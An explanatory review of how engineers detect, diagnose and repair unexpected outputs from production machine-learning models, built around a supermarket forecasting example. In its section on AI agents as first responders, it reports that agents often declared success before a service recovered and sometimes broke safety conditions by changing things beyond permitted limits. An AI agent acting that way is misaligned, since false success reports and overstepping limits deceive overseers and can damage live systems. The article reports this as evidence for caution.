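# How practitioners investigate and respond to unexpected outputs from deployed machine-learning models

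## What counts as an unexpected output, and how is the response to it studied?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An organisation deploys a model when it feeds the model live data and lets people or other software act on the results. An unexpected output is any result that surprises a person who runs or uses the model, whether or not it proves to be wrong. Practitioners are all the people who build, run or use a model as part of their job.

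Suppose a supermarket chain with 400 stores uses a model to forecast how much of each product each store will sell the next day. The inputs are past sales, prices, the weather forecast and a calendar of local events. On Tuesday morning, a stock planner sees that the forecast for bottled water at eight stores has doubled overnight. No error message has appeared, the new forecasts could be correct, and the planner must place the order by noon.

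The model may be wrong. The chain may have retrained it on Monday night with data from a month that included a one-off promotion, so that it now treats promotional sales as ordinary ones. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which reports group discussions with 37 people in banking, e-commerce and technology firms, includes a similar case. A practitioner described a model that was retrained on data that included a temporary event, adapted to it, and became less accurate once the event was over.

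The input may be wrong instead. If a sales table was loaded twice, the model received a figure of 80 bottles when the tills had recorded 40, and its forecast is reasonable for that input. Data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in the discussions that Leest and colleagues held, coming up in six of the seven.

Or the planner's expectation may be wrong. The events calendar lists a marathon that will pass those eight stores on Wednesday, but the planner had not heard about it. People's expectations of models in general can also be wrong. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), a survey of people who work with such software, 15 participants cited the difficulty of unrealistic expectations about what models can do.

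The planner sees the same figure in all of these situations, but the right response could be to retrain the model, repair the table or order the water, depending on the cause. One team in the group discussions expected its model to flag about 5 percent of cases. The team said a jump to 20 percent would mean that something was wrong with either the population or the model, and it would still have to find out which. More than one cause can also be present at once. For example, a table could load twice during a marathon. Hand-written rules often determine how a model's output is acted on, so a badly set ordering rule could double the delivery even if the forecast had not changed. One bank employee guessed that the bank had roughly a hundred such rules for every model.

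### Failures, bugs and tests

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) distinguish failures from bugs in *Faulty or Ready?*, an interview study of computer-vision developers. A failure is an observable output or behaviour that departs from the requirements. A bug is the cause of a failure, and it may lie in the data, the code, the model, the prompt (the written instructions that some models take) or the surrounding system. If the sales table loaded twice, the doubled forecast is the failure and the duplicate load is the bug. If the marathon explains the figure, the forecast is unexpected but not a failure. An expected output can also be a failure. If the calendar had left out the marathon, the shelves would have been empty by ten o'clock because the forecast stayed at its usual level, which would have surprised nobody.

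Not all writers use these terms this way. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of research, defines a bug as an imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions, but also uses the word for the mismatch itself. In the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) would drop the phrase "model bug" and ask instead how well a model fits its task, because a single wrong prediction is not usually a problem on its own. This is a good reason not to call every poor forecast a bug, but it does not apply to the duplicated table, which is still a bug.

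The chain's developers would have run an offline evaluation, a test on stored data before a model is released to live users. They might hold back last autumn's sales, have the model forecast them, and compare the forecasts with the ground truth, the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. Here the ground truth is recorded sales, which measure demand imperfectly because a store that ran out of water at noon has no record of the customers who came for it at one. In *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, Seca (2021) notes more generally that the data serve as the standard of correctness but do not always represent the problem correctly.

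Offline results are often too optimistic, and Kästner lists six common reasons. One, which particularly affects forecasts, is assigning days to the training and test sets at random. The model may then be trained on Monday and Wednesday and tested on Tuesday, although in live use it would not have Wednesday's data when predicting Tuesday. Another is using test data in preparing the training data. Kästner reproduces a demonstration with 200 cases, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random labels, so no model should do better than a coin toss. Picking the 25 most promising columns before setting aside the test cases produces a measured accuracy of 0.76.

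A benchmark is a shared, fixed test for comparing models, such as a public collection of retail sales data used to compare forecasting methods. SIGSOFT's *The General Standard*, a set of reviewing criteria from a society of software-engineering researchers, also treats competitive comparison as the purpose of a benchmark. Kästner notes that published models for many benchmark problems score much higher on the benchmark than in production or on fresh data, partly because a whole research community has been selecting models using the same test. A good rank on a retail benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will accurately forecast bottled-water sales at eight particular stores.

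Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how the inputs relate to correct answers. If X is the inputs and Y is the number of bottles sold, the joint distribution is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change. In a hot summer, warm days become more frequent, so P(X) changes, but sales at any given temperature stay the same. If a discount shop opens next door, sales fall for the same weather and price, so P(Y | X) changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the change in inputs feature drift and the change in the relationship concept drift, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution.

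Engineers can detect a change in the inputs without knowing any correct answers. They typically need labels to detect a changed relationship, as the same paper explains, and how long labels take to arrive depends on the business. The supermarket has Wednesday's sales by Thursday, but a bank that predicts loan defaults may wait years. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, also separates natural drift, which comes from users or markets, from unnatural drift, which comes from data errors. A statistical alarm alone cannot tell the two apart, because a marathon and a table that loads twice may shift the figures by the same amount.

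Overall averages can hide unusual outputs, so engineers look at slices, which are subsets of cases examined separately, such as water sales at stores along the race route. If all 400 stores normally sell about the same amount, doubling the forecast at eight of them raises the chain-wide total by 2 percent, which could pass for normal daily variation.

### Why a trained model is different from ordinary software

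Much ordinary software fails visibly, with a crash or an entry in an error log. A machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses declines, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. The doubled forecast arrived on time and in the right format, so a dashboard of response times and error rates would not have shown the problem.

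There is also no specification against which to check a model's output. Kästner compares a model with a function that takes a date and returns the next day's date. For that function, a specification determines the right answer for every input, and one wrong answer is a bug even if the developers decide not to fix it. Developers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising cancer in a scan or predicting next Wednesday's water sales because nobody can write such a specification for them.

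Software testers call a source of known correct answers a test oracle. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the lack of one for machine-learning systems to the element of chance in how they reason. Kästner disagrees, arguing that they lack a specification. Most models return the same output whenever they receive the same input, so repeating a run doesn't show whether the output is correct. This seems right for the supermarket, where running the forecast again would most likely produce the same doubled figure. Testers do have partial substitutes for an oracle, such as building several systems for the same task and treating disagreement as a warning, but separate systems can share an error. If a crude check used last week's average sales from the duplicated table, that average would be doubled too.

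Some errors are expected. If the chain stocks 5,000 products in each of its 400 stores, the model makes two million forecasts a day. Suppose the offline evaluation showed that one forecast in a thousand was out by a factor of two. The chain should then expect 2,000 such errors every day, and a planner who finds one learns very little from it. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) cautions that one unexpected output from a single test does not necessarily mean a bug. Errors for the same product in eight neighbouring stores on the same morning are more suspicious, because random errors would rarely cluster like that.

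But a low error rate is not reassuring by itself. In Kästner's example of cancer screening, about one patient in 2,000 has the disease. A model that always answered "no cancer" would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time and would miss every patient with cancer.

### The people involved

Data scientists build and evaluate models, and tend to judge them by accuracy on held-out data. Machine-learning engineers build the pipelines that feed a model and keep it running. Product managers decide what the product is for and answer to the business for its results. In many firms, data engineers maintain the source tables. The boundaries between these roles vary from firm to firm, and Kästner admits that such descriptions of developers are oversimplified.

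The planner is a domain user, a professional who uses a model's outputs but did not build it, like a radiologist or a social worker. Members of the public are further removed from the model. The shopper who finds an empty shelf cannot see the forecast and probably does not know there was one.

Each of them knows something the others don't. The planner may know the district but have no access to the loading logs, which the engineer can read without ever having heard of the marathon. Much therefore depends on whether they talk to each other. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant told Leest and colleagues. The researchers also found that data scientists and business staff applied different standards of correctness to a model's outputs.

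According to Naveed and colleagues, existing approaches largely automate the detection of problems, but people are still substantially involved in investigation and response. Research on what happens after an unexpected output therefore has to study those people. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production.

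### How researchers study the response

Most researchers study the response by asking practitioners about it. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics and follows up freely on the answers. *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined 427 interview papers from five software-engineering venues and found that 407 used semi-structured interviews, with an average of about 17 participants per paper. Studies of debugging can be smaller. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws on hour-long conversations with five practitioners about failures in products built on language models, and *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026) draws on shorter ones with nine people who work with data.

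Interviews can reveal why an engineer suspected the table before the model, or whom the planner telephoned, which a log may not record. But interviewees rely on memory and choose what to tell. *A longitudinal case study on the effects of an evidence-based software engineering training* (2022) notes, as a weakness of its own surveys, that people tend to remember the events most important to them. Interviews must have this weakness too, since people are more likely to remember a fault that took two weeks to find than one that somebody fixed in ten minutes. Leest and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their group discussions, which captured what people said they did. They did not compare these accounts with dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets.

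In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work through a task. Balayn and colleagues used a variant in which developers described aloud how they would investigate a prepared model. Because the researcher knows which faults the task contains, the session can reveal what participants overlook. Interviews about past work can't do this, because people can't recall bugs they never noticed. However, the sessions are less realistic than ordinary work. Participants have no pressing deadline and no colleagues to call, and they will guess that something is wrong with a model they are given to inspect.

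In contextual inquiry, the researcher watches participants do their ordinary work at their workplace and asks about it as it happens. This might reveal a planner checking the forecast against an old spreadsheet, a habit too ordinary to mention in an interview. Ethnographic observation lasts longer, often months, and also covers meetings, corridor conversations and how people gradually decide who should deal with a problem. It is an established method in software engineering, where *Ethnographic Research in Software Engineering* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 111 papers and 26 doctoral theses.

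Observation is slow, so it covers few sites, and only those that let a researcher in. An observer may also wait weeks for an unexpected output. SIGSOFT reasonably tells reviewers not to criticise a case study for low generalisability, because the limit is intrinsic to the method. Even so, a finding from one hospital does not justify a conclusion about hospitals in general.

Surveys put the same questions to many people. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), for instance, reports answers from 91 practitioners in various countries. To estimate how common a practice is, however, researchers need a random sample drawn from a list of the population, and no complete list of machine-learning practitioners exists. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, found that random sampling is rare in software engineering research.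 The alternatives are a convenience sample of whoever is easy to reach, or a purposive sample of people the researcher expects to be informative.

Percentages from samples like these describe only the respondents. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, 20 participants named the lack of explainable outputs as a difficulty, and 15 named unrealistic expectations. Both difficulties clearly exist, but a different set of respondents might have reversed the order. Random sampling is feasible inside a single firm that has a full staff list, and Baltes and Ralph give the example of a researcher drawing 20 names from 10,000 developers. The results would then apply to that firm.

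Some evidence comes directly from companies rather than through researchers. After a serious failure, a company may publish a post-mortem, a written account of what failed, why, and what will change. Post-mortems can contain technical detail that no outsider could obtain, but the company chooses which failures to write up and what to leave out.

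## What does an engineering team do when a model in production goes wrong?

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers about how they keep models working after release. All 18 had been responsible for a model in live use. The semi-structured interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes each and took place in the 2021–22 academic year. An earlier version, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), contains some details that the published one leaves out.

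Six of the engineers worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at companies with 100 to 1,000, and six at larger ones. Sixteen worked in the United States. Their products included self-driving cars, online advertising, banking software and chatbots. The researchers first recruited through their own professional contacts but saw that this favoured large West Coast firms, so they then advertised in online communities. They stopped recruiting when new interviews produced no new themes.

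The study relies on engineers' own accounts. The researchers did not interview product managers or watch anyone handle an incident. They were looking for problems that better tools could solve, which may have led them to focus on difficulties. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so most concern models that output a number, a label or a ranking.

The bottled-water forecast can show how the practices these engineers described fit together in one incident. Suppose the sales files for eight of the supermarket chain's 400 stores load twice on Monday night, and by Tuesday morning the forecasts for those stores have doubled.

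### Noticing the failure

Teams use staged release to catch failures before they reach every user. They give a new model to a small group, check the results, and extend it to larger groups if the results are good. Ten of the 18 engineers described a process like this. Some companies include a shadow stage, in which the new model runs on live data alongside the old one but nobody acts on the new model's predictions. An engineer who worked on a chatbot recalled increasing its share of traffic very slowly while product staff reported odd replies.

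This caution takes time. A manager at a large advertising company told Shankar and colleagues that trying out a new idea took more than three months. Shadow mode also cannot fully test a product recommender, because users never see its recommendations and so can't react to them. A staged release can only catch problems that occur during the release. If the chain had introduced its model in ten stores in March, that trial would not have caught the file that loaded twice in June.

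To catch later problems, teams automatically check that data values fall within plausible limits, that not too many are missing, and that each table has the expected columns. One engineer gave the example of a table that should have covered 50 US states but contained only 40.

Setting the limits is harder than writing the checks. If all the chain's stores have sales files of similar length, loading eight of the files twice adds 2 percent to the row count. A limit of 5 percent on changes in that count would miss the duplicates, while a limit of 1 percent would catch them but might also trigger an alert on a busy Saturday. An engineer at a cloud-computing company said that "no one knows how to set" the conditions that trigger an alert. Staff turnover makes this worse, because the person who chose a limit may leave without telling anyone why they chose it.

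Six engineers described on-call rotations, in which one engineer takes primary responsibility for a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for each problem, and writes up the major ones at the end of the shift. Four engineers mentioned service-level objectives, which are minimum standards such as 95 percent accuracy for an image classifier. An objective like this reduces argument about whether a system is broken, but a team can apply it only when it has correct answers to compare with the model's.

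Those answers often arrive late. An engineer at a finance company said that they took at least two weeks and that some never came, so a problem discovered today might have started two weeks ago. If that company made 10,000 predictions a day, it could make 140,000 before anyone had evidence of a fault.

Some companies pay people to label live data sooner. One engineer described a two-to-three-year effort to build a system for this, and another's company hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day. A sample of 20 can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one. A model that is 95 percent accurate will make three or more errors on about one day in 13, so three errors on a single day would be weak evidence that accuracy had fallen to 85 percent.

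When labels don't arrive promptly, teams depend more on data checks, and running many checks produces frequent false alarms. Suppose a team runs 100 independent checks a day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms on a day when nothing is wrong is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the team will have at least one on about 63 percent of such days.

The checks produce an average of one false alarm a day, or 14 in a two-week shift. If a real fault occurs once every 50 days and sets off a single alert, about 50 of every 51 alerts are false. In practice, checks are rarely independent. One late table might set off 30 of them at once, which concentrates the false alarms on fewer days without reducing their average number. Cutting each check's false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would lower the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day from 63 percent to about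 10 percent, but the wider limits this requires would also let more real faults through.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by too many false alarms. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that people were "getting bombed" with alerts. Another, who worked on recommender systems, said engineers typically ignored most alerts and estimated that 90 percent "aren't immediate", meaning someone had to acknowledge them but didn't have to act at once. This engineer could remember only one alert in years that was worth getting up for at night. At an advertising company, new staff found their first shifts so alarming that they began by shadowing a colleague. The company was building a second model to predict which alerts engineers would act on.

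Ignoring most alerts is reasonable when most are false, but it makes a real one easier to miss. Experienced engineers still preferred to see the alerts and filter them themselves, because someone who knows how the system usually behaves can learn about its state even from a false alarm. If the chain had chosen the tighter limit, the engineer on call might have acknowledged a warning about extra rows at 4 a.m. and gone back to sleep. The problem would then have become an incident only when the planner called at nine.

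### Finding the cause

The engineer opens a ticket. Ten participants had a shared queue of production bugs that every engineer added to and worked from. The queue was often too long to clear in good time, so they tagged tickets by priority. One engineer at a cybersecurity firm investigated only when there were "systematic mistakes for a large number of customers". This is a sensible way to avoid chasing random errors, but a serious fault that affects eight stores out of 400 could wait a long time.

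One common symptom was a large gap between offline and live accuracy immediately after release, which suggests that the offline evaluation differed from live use. The chain's model had been accurate for months before Tuesday, so its engineer has more reason to ask what changed on Monday night.

Data leakage, in which developers train a model on information that it won't have in live use, often causes an immediate gap between test and live performance. One form is assigning days at random to the training and test sets. An engineer at a financial technology company described another, in which the team ignored the delay in labels and trained the model with the outcome of every past case, although the most recent outcomes would not yet have arrived in live use. Engineers usually discovered leakage only after a model had made several wrong live predictions. They felt that anticipating every form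 of it was too tedious, though some looked for it when reviewing code.

To narrow down a fault, the engineers compared slices of the data. The supermarket's engineer might split the forecast errors by product, then by region, then by store, and find that all the large errors come from eight stores whose files passed through the same server. One engineer who worked on self-driving cars pointed out that a model may do poorly on a slice without any bug, because it was trained on too few examples of that situation. The remedy then is to collect more.

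Corrupted or missing data caused these engineers more trouble than gradual drift did, which fits what Leest and colleagues found. Several said that regular retraining handled gradual drift, and one company retrained its model every day. But retraining updates only what the model learns. One engineer described a feature that sorted numbers into fixed ranges. As the data changed, the ranges stopped being useful and the predictions went wrong. Frequent retraining can also spread a data fault to the model. If the chain retrained its model on Monday night after the files loaded twice, repairing the table will not be enough, because the model has already learned from the doubled sales.

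Most of the bugs participants described came up only once. One engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from text. Another found that the value the system substituted for missing data had become corrupted, and a third discovered that half the entries in one input had been missing for a "long time". A few bugs came up more than once. Four engineers mentioned swapped labels, and three had forgotten to set the random seeds that control randomness in training.

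If most bugs are unique, writing a test for each old one will do little to prevent new ones. But the interviews may make bugs seem more unusual than they are, because each engineer could describe only a few in an hour and strange ones are easier to remember. A company's complete bug queue would give a better estimate of how many are unique.

Some bugs produce hardly any symptoms. One engineer recalled a large code change that flipped some of the labels in the training data. A colleague happened to notice the error while reading the code. It would have lowered live accuracy only slightly, and the engineer couldn't think of any other way the team would have found the cause.

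### Getting the service working again

The planner has to order by noon, and the engineer may need longer than that to correct the table, retrain the model and test it again. Eight of the engineers interviewed said that responding to a production bug often took a long time, so they looked for ways to restore acceptable results first.

The simplest response is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model. At the company that retrained daily, the team could always switch back to a different model when a training run went badly. Rollback is a good choice when the new model is at fault, since the old one has a record of working. But the team loses any improvements made since then, and an old model becomes less suitable the longer it stays in use. Rollback also fixes only the model. If the chain restores last week's version but leaves the duplicated table in place, the old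 model will receive the same wrong figures and produce much the same forecast.

A fallback model is a simpler or older model that a team keeps ready for emergencies. At one advertising company, if the main model's performance drops while a "calibration model" stays within a set range, the calibration model takes over until someone repairs the main one. An engineer at another company said it was better to run a less profitable model than none. The supermarket could use average sales from the last four Tuesdays, calculated from a clean copy of the sales records. This forecast would not account for the weather, but the planner could still place an order.

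The team then has a second model to maintain, usually one less accurate than the main model. Shankar and colleagues link fallback models to alert fatigue for this reason. If false alarms keep causing the main model's predictions to be rejected, the fallback model handles more of the traffic and overall accuracy falls. Several companies also limited the damage by giving each customer a separate model. A failure then affects one customer, but the company has many more models to maintain.

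Filters were another common repair. One engineer's model kept failing to recognise the name of the Egyptian president, which has many spellings in English. Retraining would have meant going through and relabelling all the training data, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another engineer's customer-support chatbot might give a business's opening time as 9 a.m. without having any information about its hours, so the team, which the engineer said had "a lot of filters," blocked every suggested reply that contained a time.

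A filter is often better than retraining for fixing one known error. An engineer can write it quickly and predict its effect more easily, whereas retraining may change the model's answers to thousands of other inputs. But a filter can also block or alter correct outputs. If the chain capped forecasts at one and a half times last week's sales, the cap would limit the damage on Tuesday, but the next time a marathon passed those stores, it would cut a correct forecast and leave the shelves empty. The chatbot's filter must also have blocked some replies that gave the right time.

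Filters accumulate because engineers are reluctant to remove them. One engineer said that even after a model improved, removing its old filters was too risky because other parts of the system might depend on them. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of filters. Ten filters form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most of these pairs will never interact, but an engineer who changes one filter has to know which others it affects.

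The engineers called the result a "pipeline jungle", a term earlier writers had used for a tangle of data-processing steps and models. One said even simple changes had become very difficult because a person had to keep so much of the system in mind. Another described parts of a system that nobody touched, because they were already in use and the developer who knew them best had left. This happens partly because the engineer on call has an incentive to add a quick filter, which helps the same day but makes work harder months later for whoever has to change the system.

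Live failures can also improve later tests. Ten engineers described adding them to their offline evaluation data, which gives some protection against releasing a new model that repeats an old failure. At one small company, three people met every week to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar cases. A self-driving car company had moved away from relying on overall averages and also tested particular situations, such as those involving cyclists or roundabouts.

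When a team adds live failures to its test set, new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Suppose a model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right, or 95 percent, and the team adds 500 live failures that it gets wrong. Its score falls to about 90 percent, although the model has not changed. The team can still compare two models by running both on the same version of the test set. To estimate live accuracy, it needs a separate random sample of ordinary cases, because the enlarged set contains too many hard ones. A team can also end up with several versions of its evaluation at once. At a retail company, every engineer who worked on one model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, so the standard for release depended on who ran it.

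Some failures should be tested outside the model's test set. The duplicated sales file, for example, should become a test of the code that loads the data, because nobody should expect a forecasting model to produce accurate forecasts from incorrect sales figures.

### How a larger survey compares

The 91 practitioners in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* were a more international group, mostly from Pakistan, Australia and the United States. The researchers recruited 63 of them through social media, mostly by direct message, and the other 28 through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. Some of the published totals disagree by a few percentage points, so small differences between the figures mean little.

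Seventy percent had encountered problems in live systems. Of the problems they described, 38 percent involved the quality of the model's outputs, 25 percent involved slow responses, and 14 percent involved infrastructure, such as servers that could not handle peak demand. Many incidents in machine-learning systems are therefore ordinary software incidents.

Seventy-seven percent said they monitored their systems. Automatic monitoring was the most common method, at 47 percent of all participants, followed by manual checks at 19 percent and user feedback at 9 percent. Another 11 percent neither monitored their systems nor reported any problems. Some of them may have had reliable models, but others may have missed failures.

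Shankar and colleagues did not measure how long it took to identify and resolve a problem, but the survey asked about it. Sixteen percent of participants said less than a day, 44 percent one or two days, 23 percent three to five days, 4 percent a week and 12 percent longer. Participants recalled these times rather than taking them from incident records, but the answers help explain why engineers want a rollback or a filter that works the same morning.

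Both studies report that false alarms are tiring and that alert limits are hard to set. The finance engineer in the interviews called late or missing labels "the number one problem", but in the survey, all issues with data quality and availability, including missing labels, made up only 8 percent of the challenges participants described. The extra work of monitoring accounted for 40 percent, and setting up the tools for 31 percent.

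This is weak evidence that labels have become less of a problem. Only 34 percent of participants, or about 31 people, answered the question. They wrote whatever came to mind, and those still struggling to install a monitoring tool may not have reached the stage where late labels matter. The studies also differ on repairs. For poor model performance, the survey lists retraining, adjusting the model's settings and rollback, but not the output filters that were common in the interviews. People filling in a form may not think of a filter as a strategy, but an interviewer can learn about it by asking follow-up questions.

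### AI agents as first responders

In the survey question about what monitoring tools should do better, recommended fixes made up 12 percent of the selections and automatic fixes made up 10 percent. By 2026, some companies were using AI agents for parts of this work. These agents are language models that can choose and run tools, such as a log search, over a series of steps.

One argument for using agents is that investigations often depend on a few experienced people. *Shift-AI* (2026), an account from a Mercedes-Benz software company, describes a team whose method for investigating incidents "lived in people's heads". Post-mortems mostly sat in folders, and each new investigation started almost from scratch. An agent that follows a written procedure and searches old reports could make that knowledge available even at 4 a.m.

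*Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) reports results from a system of agents that investigates alerts in Adobe's online shop. One agent collects the relevant logs, another plans and carries out checks, and a third examines whether the evidence supports the proposed cause. If the diagnosis is still uncertain after five rounds, the system returns its best guess and marks it as uncertain. Over 12 weeks and 250 alerts, the agents averaged 2.3 minutes per diagnosis, compared with 18.4 for on-call engineers. They identified the faulty component in 88.4 percent of cases, versus 82.4 percent for the engineers.

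The gain in speed is too large to dismiss. The difference in accuracy, about 15 alerts in 250, is less certain because the engineers' figures come from similar alerts handled before the agents were introduced, not from the same alerts. Bharadwaj and Tu also built the system they evaluated, and they measured the time to a diagnosis, not the time until the shop worked properly again.

Developers seem keen for AI to help investigate incidents but wary of letting it change live systems. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) includes answers from 101 developers about infrastructure and operations. About 41 percent wanted help working out which services an incident had affected and which recent changes might have caused it. They also wanted people to approve any change to a live system. One wrote that AI should have no permission to do "anything but read and alert".

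Most existing systems stay within that limit. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised a person, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in live use that measured both recovery and harmful side effects.

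Tests suggest caution about relying on AI agents for repairs. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set up 20 tasks in which they introduced faults into working copies of business applications and gave each agent an hour to fix them. To pass, an agent had to restore normal service under continuing traffic. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, without damaging data or changing anything outside the permitted area. The configurations tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the best configuration passed 64.3 percent of its trials.

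Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials but still failed 672 of them. In about half of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety condition, sometimes by changing a setting again after correcting it. Across eight models, the pass rate rose only from 39.2 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

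Fu and colleagues did not test human engineers on the same tasks, so the 64.3 percent does not show that people would do better. They cite a separate test on live databases, in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4 percent of the scenarios and the best automated system did so in 17.9 percent. Agents are improving quickly, so figures from autumn 2026 may soon be out of date.

Even with a higher pass rate, the remaining failures could be worse than those people face now. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to Boris Tane, a software developer who has started a company on the premise that agents should answer alerts first and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but warns that an agent may fail to detect that it is stuck, try several repairs and make things worse. The people who eventually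 step in would then face a problem that was already too hard for the agent, in a system that the agent had changed and might still be changing.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary online services, where a failed repair usually causes errors or delays. A wrong forecast may cause neither, so an agent could stop too early with no sign that the repair had failed. It may also lack the information it needs. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the stage where a model makes predictions, and that none of their 94 sources covered a whole production system. An agent that could read only the supermarket's prediction logs would see the doubled forecasts but not the duplicated files.

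An agent that could also read the loading logs could compare all 400 stores in minutes and tell the engineer on call which eight files had loaded twice. This is a good use of an agent because a wrong diagnosis would waste only some of the engineer's time. But the engineer should approve the change and keep a copy of the original table before the agent deletes the extra rows. If the agent mistook a day of high sales for a duplicate, it would erase real sales from the records that the chain uses to train and test its next model.

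## How do developers work out why a model behaved as it did?

Research on ordinary software describes debugging as a scientific investigation. In the version Balayn and colleagues use, a developer gathers context, forms a hypothesis about the cause, prepares a test, runs it, and then either corrects the hypothesis or applies a fix.

In the supermarket's case, only eight stores have doubled forecasts, and the loading log lists two copies of each of their sales files. The engineer suspects that the extra rows caused the doubling, and can test this quickly by running the model on a copy of the table with those rows deleted. If the forecasts return to their usual level, the engineer can repair the live table. If they stay too high, the hypothesis needs correcting, and the engineer might check whether the chain retrained the model after the files had loaded twice.

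Investigations often start without an error message. One of the nine people interviewed for *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* noticed a problem only because a database query returned 200 users when they expected 207. The gap of about 3 percent came from a systematic error that assigned users to the wrong data channels.

### What professional debugging looks like

In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched seven professional developers fix problems in their usual code and analysed recordings of five others who livestreamed their programming. The 12 developers worked on 17 tasks over 11 hours, mostly in ordinary software such as web applications.

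Li and Coblenz divide the work into four steps. On average, developers spent 12 percent of their time reproducing the bug, 57 percent building a mental model of what was going wrong, 13 percent writing a fix and 18 percent checking that it worked.

This resembles the scientific version, but none of the developers stated a formal hypothesis. They voiced vague suspicions and used them to decide where to look next. One developer suspected four parts of a web application but did not check any of them straight away, and worked through the system in order, from the web page towards the database. This eventually traced the problem to a single operator in the code.

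The developers also tried to learn as little as possible about the rest of the system. One developer, working on more than a million lines of code, spent 52 minutes finding which past change had introduced a bug, because that seemed quicker than studying the code. It turned out that somebody had already fixed the bug in the latest version.

Developers tend to say in interviews that they form and test hypotheses, but researchers who watch them rarely see them do so. Li and Coblenz suggest that their findings explain this old disagreement, since both accounts could be partly right if many of the "hypotheses" are too vague to test. Interviews about debugging models may likewise make the work sound more orderly than it is.

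Models are also harder to investigate than ordinary programs. The developers in this study could pause a program at a chosen line and inspect its variables. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, has no line containing a rule such as "stools mean a dining room", because whatever it has learned is spread over a very large number of numerical weights.

Trying out a fix is slower too. The developers went through an average of 1.65 rounds of fixing and checking per task, and in nine of the 17 tasks they had to go back to their mental model after trying a fix. If each round means retraining a model overnight instead of waiting a minute, a wrong guess delays the work by a day.

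### What developers looked for in a faulty model

In their 2023 study, Balayn and colleagues gave 18 practitioners the same imaginary assignment. An intern had built a model to help blind people understand the rooms they were in. It sorted photographs into bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. The intern had collected the training photographs from the web and then left. The participants had to decide whether the company could deploy the model or should improve it first.

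All the participants had worked in industry or public organisations for at least three years, but their experience with images varied. They saw the model's test accuracy, some example photographs with its predictions, and a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model mistakes each class for each of the others. They had about an hour to describe what they would do. They had no working model to experiment with, so the study shows how they planned an investigation, not how it would have turned out.

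The researchers had planted several faults. The model called only one kitchen a dining room, and it was the only kitchen with stools, which hinted that the model was relying on the wrong objects. A more serious problem was distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data in live use. The training photographs came from a web search and showed bright, elegant rooms, but blind users would photograph ordinary homes with simple cameras. Test accuracy could not reveal this mismatch because the test photographs came from the same search.

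Most participants started with the model's wrong answers and looked for the classes it confused most often. Two experienced participants preferred to start with the rarest errors, which they thought were more informative. Only two participants, both very experienced with images, worried about the shift to darker or more ordinary photographs. Several others were not concerned because they would try to collect representative training data anyway. Six considered cases where the model might be highly confident but wrong, which are particularly hard to spot in live use.

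Three quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience discussed searching for hidden failures only when an interviewer prompted them. Some might have found the shift later, after trying the model on photographs from real homes. But the assignment included where the training photographs came from and who would use the model, so they could have raised the shift without more data.

Seventeen of the 18 participants discussed whether the model was using sensible visual cues, a question that Balayn and colleagues found largely missing from research on testing. The participants disagreed about whether a bad cue was a failure when the answer was right. Some would have accepted a model that recognised living rooms by their televisions, as long as accuracy stayed high on representative photographs. That is reasonable if a team can collect such photographs, but privacy or contracts may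 prevent it, and the problem would then go unnoticed until a blind user without a television encountered it.

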